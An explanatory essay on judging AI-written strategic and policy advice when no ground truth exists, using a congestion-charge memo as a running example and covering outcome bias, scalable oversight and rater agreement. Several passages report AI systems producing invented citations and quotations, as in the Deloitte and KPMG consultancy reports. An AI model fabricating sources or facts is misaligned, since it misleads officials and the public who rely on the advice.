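# How human evaluators judge AI-generated strategic and policy advice without ground truth

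## Why strategic and policy advice has no answer key

Strategic advice recommends what an organisation should do when it must commit money, people or reputation before it can know the result. For example, it might address whether a manufacturer should enter a new market or whether a hospital group should buy a rival. Policy advice is the equivalent for governments, and crisis advice is for decisions that must be made in hours instead of months. Consultants, civil servants and military staffs have long written such advice. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, now write it too, and people have to judge its quality.

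An evaluator is a person who rates pieces of advice or compares them. This may be the minister or executive who asked the question, an outside specialist, an investor reading business plans, or a paid rater who has never run an organisation. People use the ratings to decide whether to follow the advice, and developers use them to train an AI system to produce more of what evaluators rated highly, or to choose between systems. A misjudgement in the first use leads to one bad decision, but one that all the raters share in the second can recur in every memo the system writes afterwards.

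Felipe Csaszar, a strategy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues for the second use in his part of Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate*. He says a learning system needs a performance signal, like wins and losses in chess, and strategy has nothing comparable. One substitute he proposes is to have experts score AI-written plans against human-written ones for novelty, feasibility and expected value. But somebody then has to know whether the experts' scores are any good.

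In a hypothetical case, a city asks an AI system whether to charge drivers for entering its centre. The system writes a six-page memo recommending a €6 weekday charge. It forecasts 27,000 paid entries a day, about €40 million a year for new buses and a 15% fall in traffic, and it considers and rejects higher parking fees. Parts of the memo can be checked against a ground truth, which is an independently established correct answer. For example, 27,000 entries at €6 over 250 weekdays do come to €40.5 million. But there is no ground truth for whether the city should adopt the charge when the memo arrives, and there probably never will be.

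### Five reasons the answer is missing

Results come late. Traffic counts would change within weeks of the first charge, but shops take years to close or relocate, and families take years to decide that they can do without a second car. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the essay that opens the special issue of *Strategy Science* on AI, makes the same point about business. It says that the most ambitious strategies, those that rest on a new theory of how a business could work, may take years to evaluate. The delay is a bigger problem with AI advice, because the developer will probably have replaced the system by the time the results are known, and the track record will then describe a model that is no longer in use.

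The city also sees the result of only one choice. If it introduces the charge, it never observes the same streets in the same years under higher parking fees. If it votes the charge down, it never learns how good the advice was, and the *Strategy Science* editors note that a strategy nobody pursues may never be evaluated. A similar city that did raise its parking fees would supply some evidence, though opponents could argue over every difference between the two cities. Outcomes also exist only for advice that somebody found convincing enough to follow, which skews the evidence.

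Chance would blur the verdict even if results came promptly. A recession in the year of the charge empties the roads, and a rail strike fills them. To see how much this matters, make the problem far easier than it is. Suppose that every decision eventually turns out plainly right or plainly wrong, that the decisions are independent of one another, and that one adviser is right 60% of the time and another 50%. How many resolved decisions does it take to tell them apart? The usual standards are a 5% two-sided test, which accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference between two equally good advisers, and 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. The number of decisions needed from each adviser is then roughly

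$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.24 + 0.25)}{0.01} \approx 385$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two hit rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve that correspond to the two standards. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so call it 390 each. A company that took five major decisions a year on each adviser's word would need 78 years. Narrowing the gap to 60% against 55% raises the requirement to about 1,530. An adviser who is right ten percentage points more often would be well worth having, and hardly any board or cabinet could recognise one from results.

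Advice also changes the situation it describes. Once the council publishes the memo, drivers' groups organise and shopkeepers lobby for exemptions, and the scheme that comes into force is no longer the one the system assessed. A company's rivals react to its strategy in the same way. Sometimes a judgement brings about its own confirmation. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) retells the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had frequent hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and his hunches came true. Advice can also prevent what it predicts. If the council heeds a warning that buses will be overcrowded and orders more of them, the overcrowding does not happen and the warning looks mistaken.

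Finally, people value outcomes differently, and even complete information would not resolve those differences. Suppose the city knew every effect of the charge: 14% less traffic, cleaner air, eleven closed shops, and night-shift nurses who pay €6 because no bus runs when they need one. A resident with asthma and the owner of one of the closed shops could agree on all of these effects and still disagree about whether the memo was good advice.

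### Decision quality and outcome bias

If results cannot show whether a recommendation was good, an evaluator can still judge whether it was sensible given the evidence available when the system made it. Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the chooser could know at the time, regardless of what happened afterwards. A surgeon, for example, can make the right choice and still lose the patient. Decision analysts regard this distinction between a good decision and a good outcome as elementary.

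Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested how well people separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. They use "outcome bias" to mean rating the same decision higher or lower because of how it turned out. In the first of five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain from a heart condition and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Every student read this case twice, spaced well apart among the other cases, once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one. The students were instructed to judge the decision itself and the quality of the thinking behind it.

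The third experiment replaced surgery with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so that nobody could suspect the decision maker of knowing more than the evaluator. It also let Baron and Hershey reveal what the rejected option would have paid, which in medicine usually stays unknown. Some of the mean ratings:

| Decision | Scale | Rating after the better result | Rating after the worse result |
|---|---|---|---|
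| Physician chooses heart surgery | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | −3 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | −3 to 3 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Man takes an 80% chance of $300 over a sure $200 | −30 to 30 | 7.5 (wins $300) | −6.5 (wins nothing) |
| Man takes the sure $200 instead | −30 to 30 | 15.1 (gamble would have paid nothing) | 9.3 (gamble would have paid $300) |

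The last row is odd because the man gets $200 either way, yet people still think less of his choice when the option he rejected would have paid more.

Knowing that outcomes should not count did little to prevent the bias. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether outcomes should count, and seven said that outcomes were irrelevant to the quality of a decision. Those seven showed the bias anyway, as did all four students who believed they had ignored the outcomes. In the fourth experiment, the bias also affected predictions of how competent the physician would be in the future.

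The fifth experiment, with 111 students, is the most telling because the student who reasoned better got the worse outcome. Another student draws a card from one of two decks, and red wins $20. One deck is half red, and the other is a mystery deck whose composition is unknown. In one version, the student draws first from the mystery deck and then from the half-red deck. A red card from the mystery deck is some reason to stay with it, and a black card is a reason to leave, so a student who loses and then switches has reasoned better than one who wins and then switches. Participants nevertheless became more willing to let the winner choose on their behalf (13 more, 1 less) and less willing to let the loser do so (3 more, 12 less).

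These were small samples of students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome, as an evaluator in real life would. Ratings after success exceeded ratings after failure by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on who had made the decision, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original 1988 study. Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64, though this estimate is less certain (0.21 to 1.08) because the group was smaller. Neither study used people who judge strategy or policy for a living.

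Baron and Hershey name two situations in which evaluators can fairly treat outcomes as evidence of a decision's quality. First, an evaluator who does not know what the decision maker knew can reasonably infer something from the outcome. If there is no other evidence, a disaster is an initial reason to suspect a bad decision. Second, in a run of similar decisions, each outcome improves the estimate of the odds for the next one. Both situations apply to AI advice. If traffic collapses after the city's decision, that is a reason to re-examine how the system reached its advice, especially if the evaluator never saw its reasoning. The collapse is weak evidence against a memo whose data and reasoning the evaluator has already read in full.

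An evaluator who rates the memo before the council votes cannot be biased by the outcome, which is one advantage of having no answer key.

### Reliability and validity

When evaluators judge decision quality in advance, the scores depend on their judgment instead of on results, so the scores themselves need checking. Reliability is how consistent a score is, such as whether the same evaluator gives the same memo the same mark a month later, or whether two evaluators working independently agree. Validity is whether the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too heavy.

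Inconsistency alone can make judgements less accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality-test profiles. He then fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's answers. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied each clinician's own habits consistently.

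But evaluators can be consistent and still be wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israel Defense Forces, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, yet he still felt certain. Whole professions can also agree on a mistake. In the dialogue that Chatterji and colleagues published, Teppo Felin argues against Csaszar and imagines an LLM trained on all the scientific text of 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Such a model would label the idea that the earth goes round the sun delusional. Felin is criticizing AI, which he thinks can only recombine the past, but his example applies at least as well to human evaluators. A panel of scholars in 1633 would probably have marked Galileo down too, and their scores would have agreed closely.

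A city can measure reliability in an afternoon by having two evaluators score the memo independently, but it can't measure the validity of their scores for the central recommendation because it has nothing to compare them with.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How much this matters depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), follows the AI researcher Jan Leike in placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, so applying its terms to strategy and policy extends its argument.

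Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise one without trouble. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong and not merely varied. Averaging more evaluators helps when their errors scatter in all directions, but when the errors all lean the same way, it produces a more precise wrong answer.

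The memo contains all of these. Its revenue calculation is crisp. Whether the memo is clearly written is fuzzy, but most readers can judge it. Whether a 15% fall in traffic would last through two elections and a campaign for exemptions is fuzzy at best, and may be hard to supervise if councillors consistently underestimate how quickly voters get used to a charge or turn against it.

The lack of an answer key does the most harm when researchers try to show that human judgement on a task is biased, because they need the right answer for at least some examples. Without it, an honest difference of opinion is hard to tell from a shared blind spot, which can even look like consensus. As a partial solution, Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that a specialist can judge and a layperson cannot, using the specialist's verdict as ground truth. For example, a traffic engineer could check whether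 councillors misjudge how many drivers a €6 charge deters. This method doesn't work for questions that specialists can't answer either.

Human approval therefore does not establish that advice is correct. It is even weaker evidence when developers have trained the system on human approval, because the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. In most fields, repeated trials eventually expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Physicists could repeat the experiment, but a city that adjusts or abolishes its charge cannot repeat the same decade under the new policy.

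### When expert intuition deserves trust

The natural reply is to hire evaluators with experience. Kahneman and Klein spent several years on the question of when that works. They came to it as opponents: Kahneman had made his career showing how experts go wrong, Klein studying firefighters and nurses who were strikingly right. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, that is, stable links between signs that a person could pick up and what happens next, or between actions and their results. And the person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal. (They call such an environment "high-validity", a different use of the word from the validity of a score.)

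Fire commanders meet both conditions. There are probably early signs that a burning building is about to collapse, and an experienced commander has seen those signs followed by a collapse. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

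Policy does badly on the first condition wherever it depends on distant political events. Kahneman and Klein describe the environment for long-term political forecasts as, to a good approximation, zero-validity. They rely on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found after some fifteen years of work that experienced experts forecast such events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Strategy as a whole is less hopeless, because uncertainty does not rule out skill. Kahneman and Klein count both warfare and poker as highly uncertain but highly valid, since the best moves reliably improve the odds. Competition between firms might well be similar in places.

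The second condition is harder to satisfy. A poker player sees thousands of hands and learns each result within minutes, but a chief executive may buy four companies in a career, and each of the five reasons above limits what she can learn from them. Experience under these conditions can make people confident without making them skilled, and they can't tell the difference by introspection. Kahneman and Klein observe that confidence often depends on how coherent the information is rather than how good it is. An evaluator's confidence in a coherent six-page memo is therefore mainly evidence of its coherence.

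They also found that professionals are usually expert at some parts of their work and not others. Auditors, for example, can be expert on accounts receivable but poor at detecting fraud. So whether an evaluator of the memo is an expert depends on which claim they are judging. A traffic engineer who has compared hundreds of forecasts with later counts has earned some trust on the 15%, but that experience is no reason to trust their view on whether the charge will outlast the mayor. A long-serving councillor may know which objections will bring people to the public gallery next month. Nobody involved has had practice at predicting the charge's effect on the city centre in ten years' time.

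### Measurability and delegation

Organisations face the same lack of feedback when they decide how much to leave to the machine. The *Strategy Science* editors predict in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that AI will enter strategy first where its performance is most measurable, and not where the reasoning is deepest. Their model is algorithmic trading: once a trusted measure showed that the machines did better, competition quickly pushed the decisions over to them. They expect four conditions to set the pace elsewhere:

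- whether anyone can score the decisions credibly and repeatedly;
- whether the organisation can limit or reverse the damage from an error;
- whether it can state what "good" means without inviting the system to game the definition;
- whether it can assign responsibility and audit the system's behaviour.

On this account, an AI system would set the hourly level of the city's charge long before anyone let it decide whether the city should have one. Sensors measure the effect of a price change the same day, a cap on the price limits the damage, and the target is a number. The decision whether to charge at all has few of these features.

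The editors argue for this prediction but do not test it. They say they do not know whether AI will get better at strategy by reasoning better about causes or by some other route that merely scores well. They also want the field to build the missing measures, including benchmarks and simulations that would give evidence of decision quality before outcomes arrive.

Their prediction is about authority, however, which AI doesn't need in order to give advice. The editors say AI is already widely used to scan markets and draft analyses, while people keep the final decision. A council can commission an AI memo on the congestion charge today without meeting any of the four conditions. As long as a person signs off, AI advice can therefore spread fastest on questions where nobody can score it, and the safeguard is only as good as that person's ability to tell a sound memo from a merely plausible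 one.

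## Separating what can be checked from what must be judged

An evaluator can begin by separating the claims that have right answers from those that don't. The memo on the €6 charge calculated its revenue correctly, so a faulty memo makes a better example. Suppose a larger city asks an AI system the same question, and the new memo recommends charging $6 for each vehicle that enters the centre. About 40,000 vehicles enter each day, and the charge would apply on 250 days a year. The memo predicts a 15% fall in traffic and gross revenue of $60 million a year (before running costs). It describes the scheme as fair because drivers would pay for the congestion they cause, and it compares the charge only with doing nothing.

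### The six parts of a recommendation

Nearly everything in such a memo belongs to one of six types, and each needs its own check.

| Part | In the memo | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Cited fact | 40,000 vehicles enter each day | Open the source and see whether it gives this number, for which year and which streets |
| Calculation | $60 million a year | Redo the sum from the memo's own figures |
| Causal claim | Charges in other cities made people drive less | See how the studies ruled out other explanations |
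| Forecast | Traffic here will fall by 15% | Compare it with the spread of results in similar cities, and write it down precisely enough to score later |
| Value choice | It is fair that drivers pay | Establish who gains and who loses, then leave the weighing to the elected council |
| Proposed action | Adopt the charge | Compare it with the alternatives, and ask whether the city has the power to do it and could undo it |

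A single sentence often contains several of these kinds of claim. For example, "The charge will cut traffic by 15%, as it did in a similar city" contains a cited fact, a causal claim and a forecast, and only the forecast is about the city that has to decide. Even if the charge did cut traffic by 15% in the similar city, it could have half that effect in the deciding city if fewer people there live near a bus stop.

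In *DeepFact*, a study of how to check research reports written by AI systems, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) kept sentences whole because breaking them into smaller claims introduces errors. Checkers could also consult the full report, since a sentence can be ambiguous out of context. They failed a sentence if any part of it was wrong.

### The missing $9 million

The memo's multiplication is correct: 40,000 vehicles at $6 on 250 days comes to $60 million. But that assumes that every driver who comes today will keep coming and pay. If traffic falls by 15%, as the memo predicts, 34,000 vehicles enter each day and the city collects

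$$34{,}000 \times \$6 \times 250 = \$51 \text{ million.}$$

The memo counts 6,000 drivers a day twice, once as paying the charge and once as staying away because of it. Each percentage point by which the charge reduces traffic also reduces the city's revenue from it by $600,000 a year.

Checking the figures one at a time would not have exposed this error, because the total would be $9 million too high even if the traffic count were accurate, the forecast reasonable and the multiplication correct. The evaluator has to use the result of each part when checking the others.

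Correcting the sum leaves most of the decision open. The $51 million is accurate only if the 15% is, and it will shrink further if the council exempts taxis or residents. The charge also falls harder on poorer drivers. Someone who drives in on all 250 days pays $1,500 a year, which is 5% of a $30,000 salary but 1% of a $150,000 one. The city could find out how many people on low wages drive in and have no bus, but the council would still have to judge how much hardship is acceptable. The memo also leaves out alternatives such as higher parking fees, a charge at peak hours only, and bus lanes.

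### How well people check facts

It is usually easier to judge whether a cited document supports a claim than whether the claim is true. For *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of AI-written expert reports, two people independently judged whether the cited document supported each of 100 claims, which required it to contain the core of the claim clearly and directly. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For *NewsBench* (2026), experts verifying claims in AI news reporting reached only 0.39 on a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha, and senior experts settled the final labels. The comparison is rough because the material differed.

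Checking citations is also less useful. Huang and colleagues point out that it misses every claim without a citation and passes claims whose sources are outdated or cherry-picked.

The research team also measured how often specialists were right, which can't be inferred from agreement. They recruited PhD-level researchers, had AI systems write reports on questions from each researcher's own field, and let each choose the three reports they felt most confident about. The claims to be checked included 143 with known answers. Of these, 23 were true and 120 had been falsified by the team, for example by swapping cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They reported high confidence but got only 60.8% right, so they must have missed at least 33 of the falsified claims. Rejecting every claim without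 reading it would have scored 84%. The specialists' accuracy reached 90.9% after three further rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI checkers.

This kind of checking is slow. The study's 944-claim benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert time, so a council officer with an afternoon should start with the claims that would change the recommendation if they were wrong. That means checking the 40,000, which every revenue figure in the memo depends on, before the date of another city's scheme, which probably affects nothing else. Huang and colleagues also picked claims by importance and risk, and 27% of the genuine claims in their test set turned out to be unsupported. That rate applies to consequential or suspicious claims, not to the average sentence.

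### Grading the strength of evidence

Suppose the evaluator finds the 15% figure in the cited source, a neighbouring city's transport report that compares car counts from before and after a charge began. The report is highly relevant, but it is weak evidence that the charge caused the fall, because fuel prices, for example, may have jumped in the same month. A study that also followed a similar city without a charge would be stronger evidence. A systematic review, which gathers and appraises all the studies on a question by a stated method, would normally be stronger still.

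AI summaries tend to obscure these differences. In *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*, Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes how it dealt with this in Policy Atlas, a tool that finds and summarises research for policymakers. The developers first had a language model give each document up to five stars using a rubric, a written list of criteria. The ratings were inconsistent, and users couldn't see where they came from.

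The developers then split the judgement into steps. One model screens each title and abstract for relevance. Another assigns the document to a category of evidence and gives a short explanation that users can read. Each category has a fixed starting score, from one star for expert opinion to five for systematic reviews and meta-analyses (which pool the numbers from several studies). Simple rules then adjust the score, for example by lowering it for causal studies with small samples. For a group of documents on the same type of policy, the tool takes the highest qualifying score and caps it if, say, only one study supports it.

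On 90 documents that people had already labelled, the best model chose the right category 76.7% of the time, so scoring began from the wrong category for about one in four. Because the tool reads only titles and abstracts, a careless trial can start with the same score as a careful one. Nesta also scores randomised trials, which assign a policy at random, the same as studies that approximate a trial without random assignment. It accepts this loss of precision to keep the scale readable.

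The ranking also applies only to questions about whether something works. Nesta gives the example of adult social care, where policymakers may care more about how people experienced a service, which makes interviews the better evidence. In the congestion case, interviews with night-shift nurses would provide little evidence about whether a charge cuts traffic, but they would be more useful than a systematic review of traffic counts for learning how the nurses would get home. An evaluator should therefore grade a source separately for each claim it is used to support, rather than once for the whole memo.

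### The Deloitte report

In 2025, the Australian government paid for a report whose sources nobody had properly checked. The consulting firm Deloitte Australia had a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare. According to *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (Associated Press, 2025), its 237-page report cited academic work that did not exist and attributed invented words to a federal court judge. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors. He first noticed a book attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a constitutional lawyer. He had never heard of the book, and its title seemed to be outside her field.

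Letters in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (Australia's freedom of information law) show that the department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code. Deloitte later acknowledged also using generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and said this had probably contributed to the errors. The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive, a trade news site, confirmed the repayment. Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and stood by every finding and recommendation.

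A simple check that each reference exists would have missed one of the problems alleged in the file, because finding it requires reading the cited article. According to a journalist's enquiry, the report cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to justify a principle of system design, but the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

### What a fabricated reference shows about the rest

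In September 2025, the department warned Deloitte that the errors risked undermining the substance of the analysis, but by October it was telling reporters that the substance had survived. That may be true, since a review of an IT system can rest on an examination of the code rather than on the law journals in its footnotes. But if a firm can delete a source without changing any conclusion, no conclusion depended on that source, and readers still need to know what the conclusions did depend on. Rudge called the citations "tokens of legitimacy". He thought the invented quotation was worse, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

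*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an analysis of 100 fabricated citations at a leading AI conference, rejects the idea that they are formatting errors. A citation is a claim that evidence exists, so a fabricated one is a false claim. For each fabrication, the evaluator should find the statement it was cited for, look for other support, and ask whether the recommendation needs that statement.

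A fabricated reference shows that nobody opened the source before publication, which makes every other citation from the same process doubtful. It is less clear whether the arguments should be doubted too. In the largest study of the problem, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and attributed the rise in untraceable titles since the arrival of LLMs to AI. The rate of such references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts rejected by moderators at the preprint site arXiv as in accepted ones. The moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, so invented references probably do accompany other faults. But most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that the typical author accepted some of an AI's suggestions without reading them and that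 the rest of the author's work may be fine.

Nobody has shown that Deloitte's findings about the IT system were wrong, whereas the errors in a KPMG report on AI agents affected the examples that made up its substance. KPMG, another Big Four firm, withdrew the report after organisations it had used as examples, including the bank UBS and Transport for London, called its claims about them untrue or misleading. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* reports that GPTZero found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations correctly pointed to their source and that nearly half its claims were false, unsupported or wrongly attributed. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI text and gains from such discoveries, but the Financial Times verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*.

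So a bad reference is a reason to check the important parts of the advice more closely, but finding one can't replace that check. Clean references are also weak reassurance, because the unsupported claims that Huang and colleagues found came from AI systems that could search for real sources.

### Specialists who can only rule options out

Once the memo is divided into parts, the city can send each part to someone who knows the subject. But perhaps no one knows enough to say which option is best, and each expert can only rule out an option. A cardiologist, for example, can often rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial answers.

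The method needs multiple-choice questions with one correct option each, and one specialist per option. For each question, the organiser picks a specialist at random and asks only whether that specialist's option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the organiser knows the answer; otherwise, the organiser rules out that option and checks whether the AI system had chosen it.

Suppose there are four options and the system avoids the ruled-out one on 90% of the questions where the specialist said no. A wrong answer can be any of three wrong options, so it coincides with the ruled-out one only a third of the time. The 10% of answers caught in this way therefore stand for about 30% wrong answers, and the system's accuracy is about 70%. With $K$ options and $q$ as the share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option, the estimate is

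$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

This method needs a larger sample. Matching the precision of one full answer takes $1 + (K-2)/A$ rejections, where $K$ is the number of options and $A$ is the true accuracy. That is about 3.9 rejections in this example, but 71 with 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time. Yin and colleagues had this problem when they tested a system that had to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Estimates from rejections alone varied widely, and combining them with a few full answers made the results more stable.

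No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the rejections from answer keys they already had, so every rejection was correct, which would not be true of real specialists. They also say the method may not suit open-ended questions that are hard to turn into multiple choice.

The congestion charge is one of those. A council could list four options, but there may be no single correct one, and city specialists don't each cover a single option. A lawyer can say whether the law allows each of the four, and a bus planner can say whether each has enough buses. Between them they might reject all four or none. The arithmetic is then useless, but the rejections still help. If the lawyer says that the city has no power to charge drivers without a new state law, the council learns more than it would from another opinion on the 15%. An option that no specialist rejects may still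 have problems that nobody was asked to look for.

### What splitting misses

The recommendation can be bad even if every part of the memo passes. Suppose the corrected memo accurately says that the charge starts in January, that its revenue will pay for new buses, and that the buses take 18 months to arrive. For a year and a half, people would pay to drive because they have no other way to travel. The finance officer approved the revenue and the transport officer approved the delivery date, but neither had any reason to compare the two. After the specialists finish, someone has to reread the whole memo and follow the plan month by month.

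Omissions are even harder to check, because going through the memo sentence by sentence doesn't reveal what it leaves out. The memo doesn't mention higher parking fees or the night-shift nurses. An evaluator can guard against this by listing the options and the groups of people affected before opening the memo, then looking for what is missing. This takes about half an hour and finds only the omissions that the evaluator was able to think of.

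## Setting criteria and measuring whether evaluators agree

Whoever rereads the whole memo has to turn many findings into a verdict the council can use. Suppose two people do this for the memo on the $6 charge, and one gives it 4 out of 5 while the other gives it 2. One may have been careless. They may also have different ideas of what a 4 means, expect different effects on traffic, or disagree about whether low-wage drivers should pay for cleaner air. The council can't tell which from the scores alone, and each explanation calls for a different remedy.

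### Four ways to record a judgement

The simplest format is a single score for the whole memo. It is quick, and the evaluator can take into account faults that nobody thought to list in advance, such as the 18 months without new buses. But two evaluators who both give a 3 may have found different faults, and nobody could tell from the scores.

A rubric gives each criterion its own score. For the memo's treatment of alternatives, the levels might be:

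- 0: compares the charge only with doing nothing
- 1: names other options but gives no reasons for rejecting them
- 2: compares at least two other options on cost and traffic
- 3: also compares them on who gains and who loses

The $6 memo gets a 0. The first city's memo, which considered and rejected higher parking fees, fits neither a score of 1 nor a score of 2, so the rubric needs revising.

With a rubric, evaluators judge the same things and can see where they disagree. The total score is usually the weak point. If six criteria count equally, a memo that gets full marks on five and 0 on alternatives still scores 15 out of 18, even though the council would be adopting the charge without seeing options that might be better. Nesta capped its evidence scores to prevent a similar problem, and a city could cap the total whenever a serious fault affects the recommendation itself.

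In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator only says which of two memos is better. This removes differences in strictness, because a harsh marker and a generous one can still pick the same winner. However, comparing every pair of ten memos takes 45 comparisons, and the winner may still be a bad memo. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three evaluators rank three memos ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Such a cycle suggests that the evaluators are weighing different qualities, which average scores would have hidden.

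Written reasons take longest and produce no number, but someone else can check them. Another evaluator could check the claim that "the revenue includes 6,000 drivers a day who will have stopped coming", but not a score of 2 with no explanation. Evaluators can invent reasons for a score they have already settled on, so it is safer to write the reasons before scoring.

### New Zealand's Policy Quality Framework

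New Zealand's government assesses policy papers with a checklist, written comments and an overall score. Every agency with a policy budget must have a random sample of its policy papers marked after delivery and publish the average score in its annual report. *A guide for panels assessing policy advice papers* (2025), from the Policy Project in the prime minister's department, explains how to mark the papers.

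A panel usually has three to five members. Each one reads the paper alone and works through 17 elements under four headings (context, analysis, advice and action), ticking yes, no or not applicable. The elements include whether the paper covers a range of options, sets out the limits of its analysis, shows who gains and who loses, and is frank with the minister if the minister's preferred course is a poor one. Each member also writes comments and gives a preliminary score. The panel then meets and agrees on one score out of 5, with half points allowed. A 3 means ministers could base a decision on the paper despite some shortfalls. A 4 means the paper meets every relevant standard and minor changes would only have added polish. A 5 goes to "a polished product" that offers something extra.

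Panels are not allowed to raise a score because the author was short of time. Before they finish, they list all the papers and their scores on a board and ask whether papers with the same score are equally good. This is effectively a round of pairwise comparisons, and it reveals whether the panel has grown stricter or more generous during the day.

The $6 memo would lose marks for omitting alternatives. A panel might well miss its $9 million error, because the framework lists grammar, punctuation and spelling mistakes but not arithmetic ones. The panel could still catch the error under the general heading of analysis, but only if a member redid the sum.

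### Marking the same papers twice

An evaluation published in 2021 reported doubts about whether New Zealand's agencies applied the scale consistently. The prime minister's department therefore asked four experienced assessors to mark 52 papers from 26 agencies again without seeing the original scores. Scott (2023), in *Policy Quality Framework Independent Panel Review of Papers*, reports the results:

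| Original score | Papers | New average | Given the same score again | Within half a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 3.06 | 44% | 88% |
| 4 | 27 | 3.22 | 19% | 41% |

Scott, who chaired the panel, concludes that agencies scored the 3s fairly consistently and the 4s too generously. But the 3s may have kept their scores mainly because the panel gave nearly everything about a 3. The agencies had placed the two groups a full mark apart, and the panel placed them only 0.16 apart (95% interval roughly −0.1 to 0.4, based on a standard deviation of about 0.49 within each group). Some narrowing is normal when anyone re-marks papers chosen for their scores, because luck helped some of the high ones. Even so, a minister would have learned very little from the difference between a 3 and a 4.

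The panel offers several explanations. Some assessors seem to start from a perfect paper and deduct marks for faults, while others reward good practice, and the wording of the scale supports both approaches. Agency panels often knew the background to a paper, which the new panel had to find in the paper itself. Assessors may also hesitate to tell a colleague that a paper failed. The new panel scored ten of the 52 papers below 3.

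The check was not fully independent, because Scott works for NZIER, the economics consultancy that had marked about half of the papers the first time. The new scores were somewhat closer to NZIER's than to the agencies' own. With only two papers from each agency, the panel couldn't say whether one agency was stricter than another. Its four members also reported joint scores, so the results don't show how far they disagreed.

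### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of identical scores is a poor measure of agreement, because evaluators who give nearly everything the same score will agree most of the time without having judged anything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that occurred, $D_o$, with the disagreement that would be expected if someone shuffled the same answers at random, $D_e$:

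$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose two evaluators separately decide whether each memo in two batches of ten considers enough alternatives. In each batch, they agree on eight memos.

| Batch | Both say yes | Both say no | They disagree | $D_o$ | $D_e$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Nearly all yes | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.06 |

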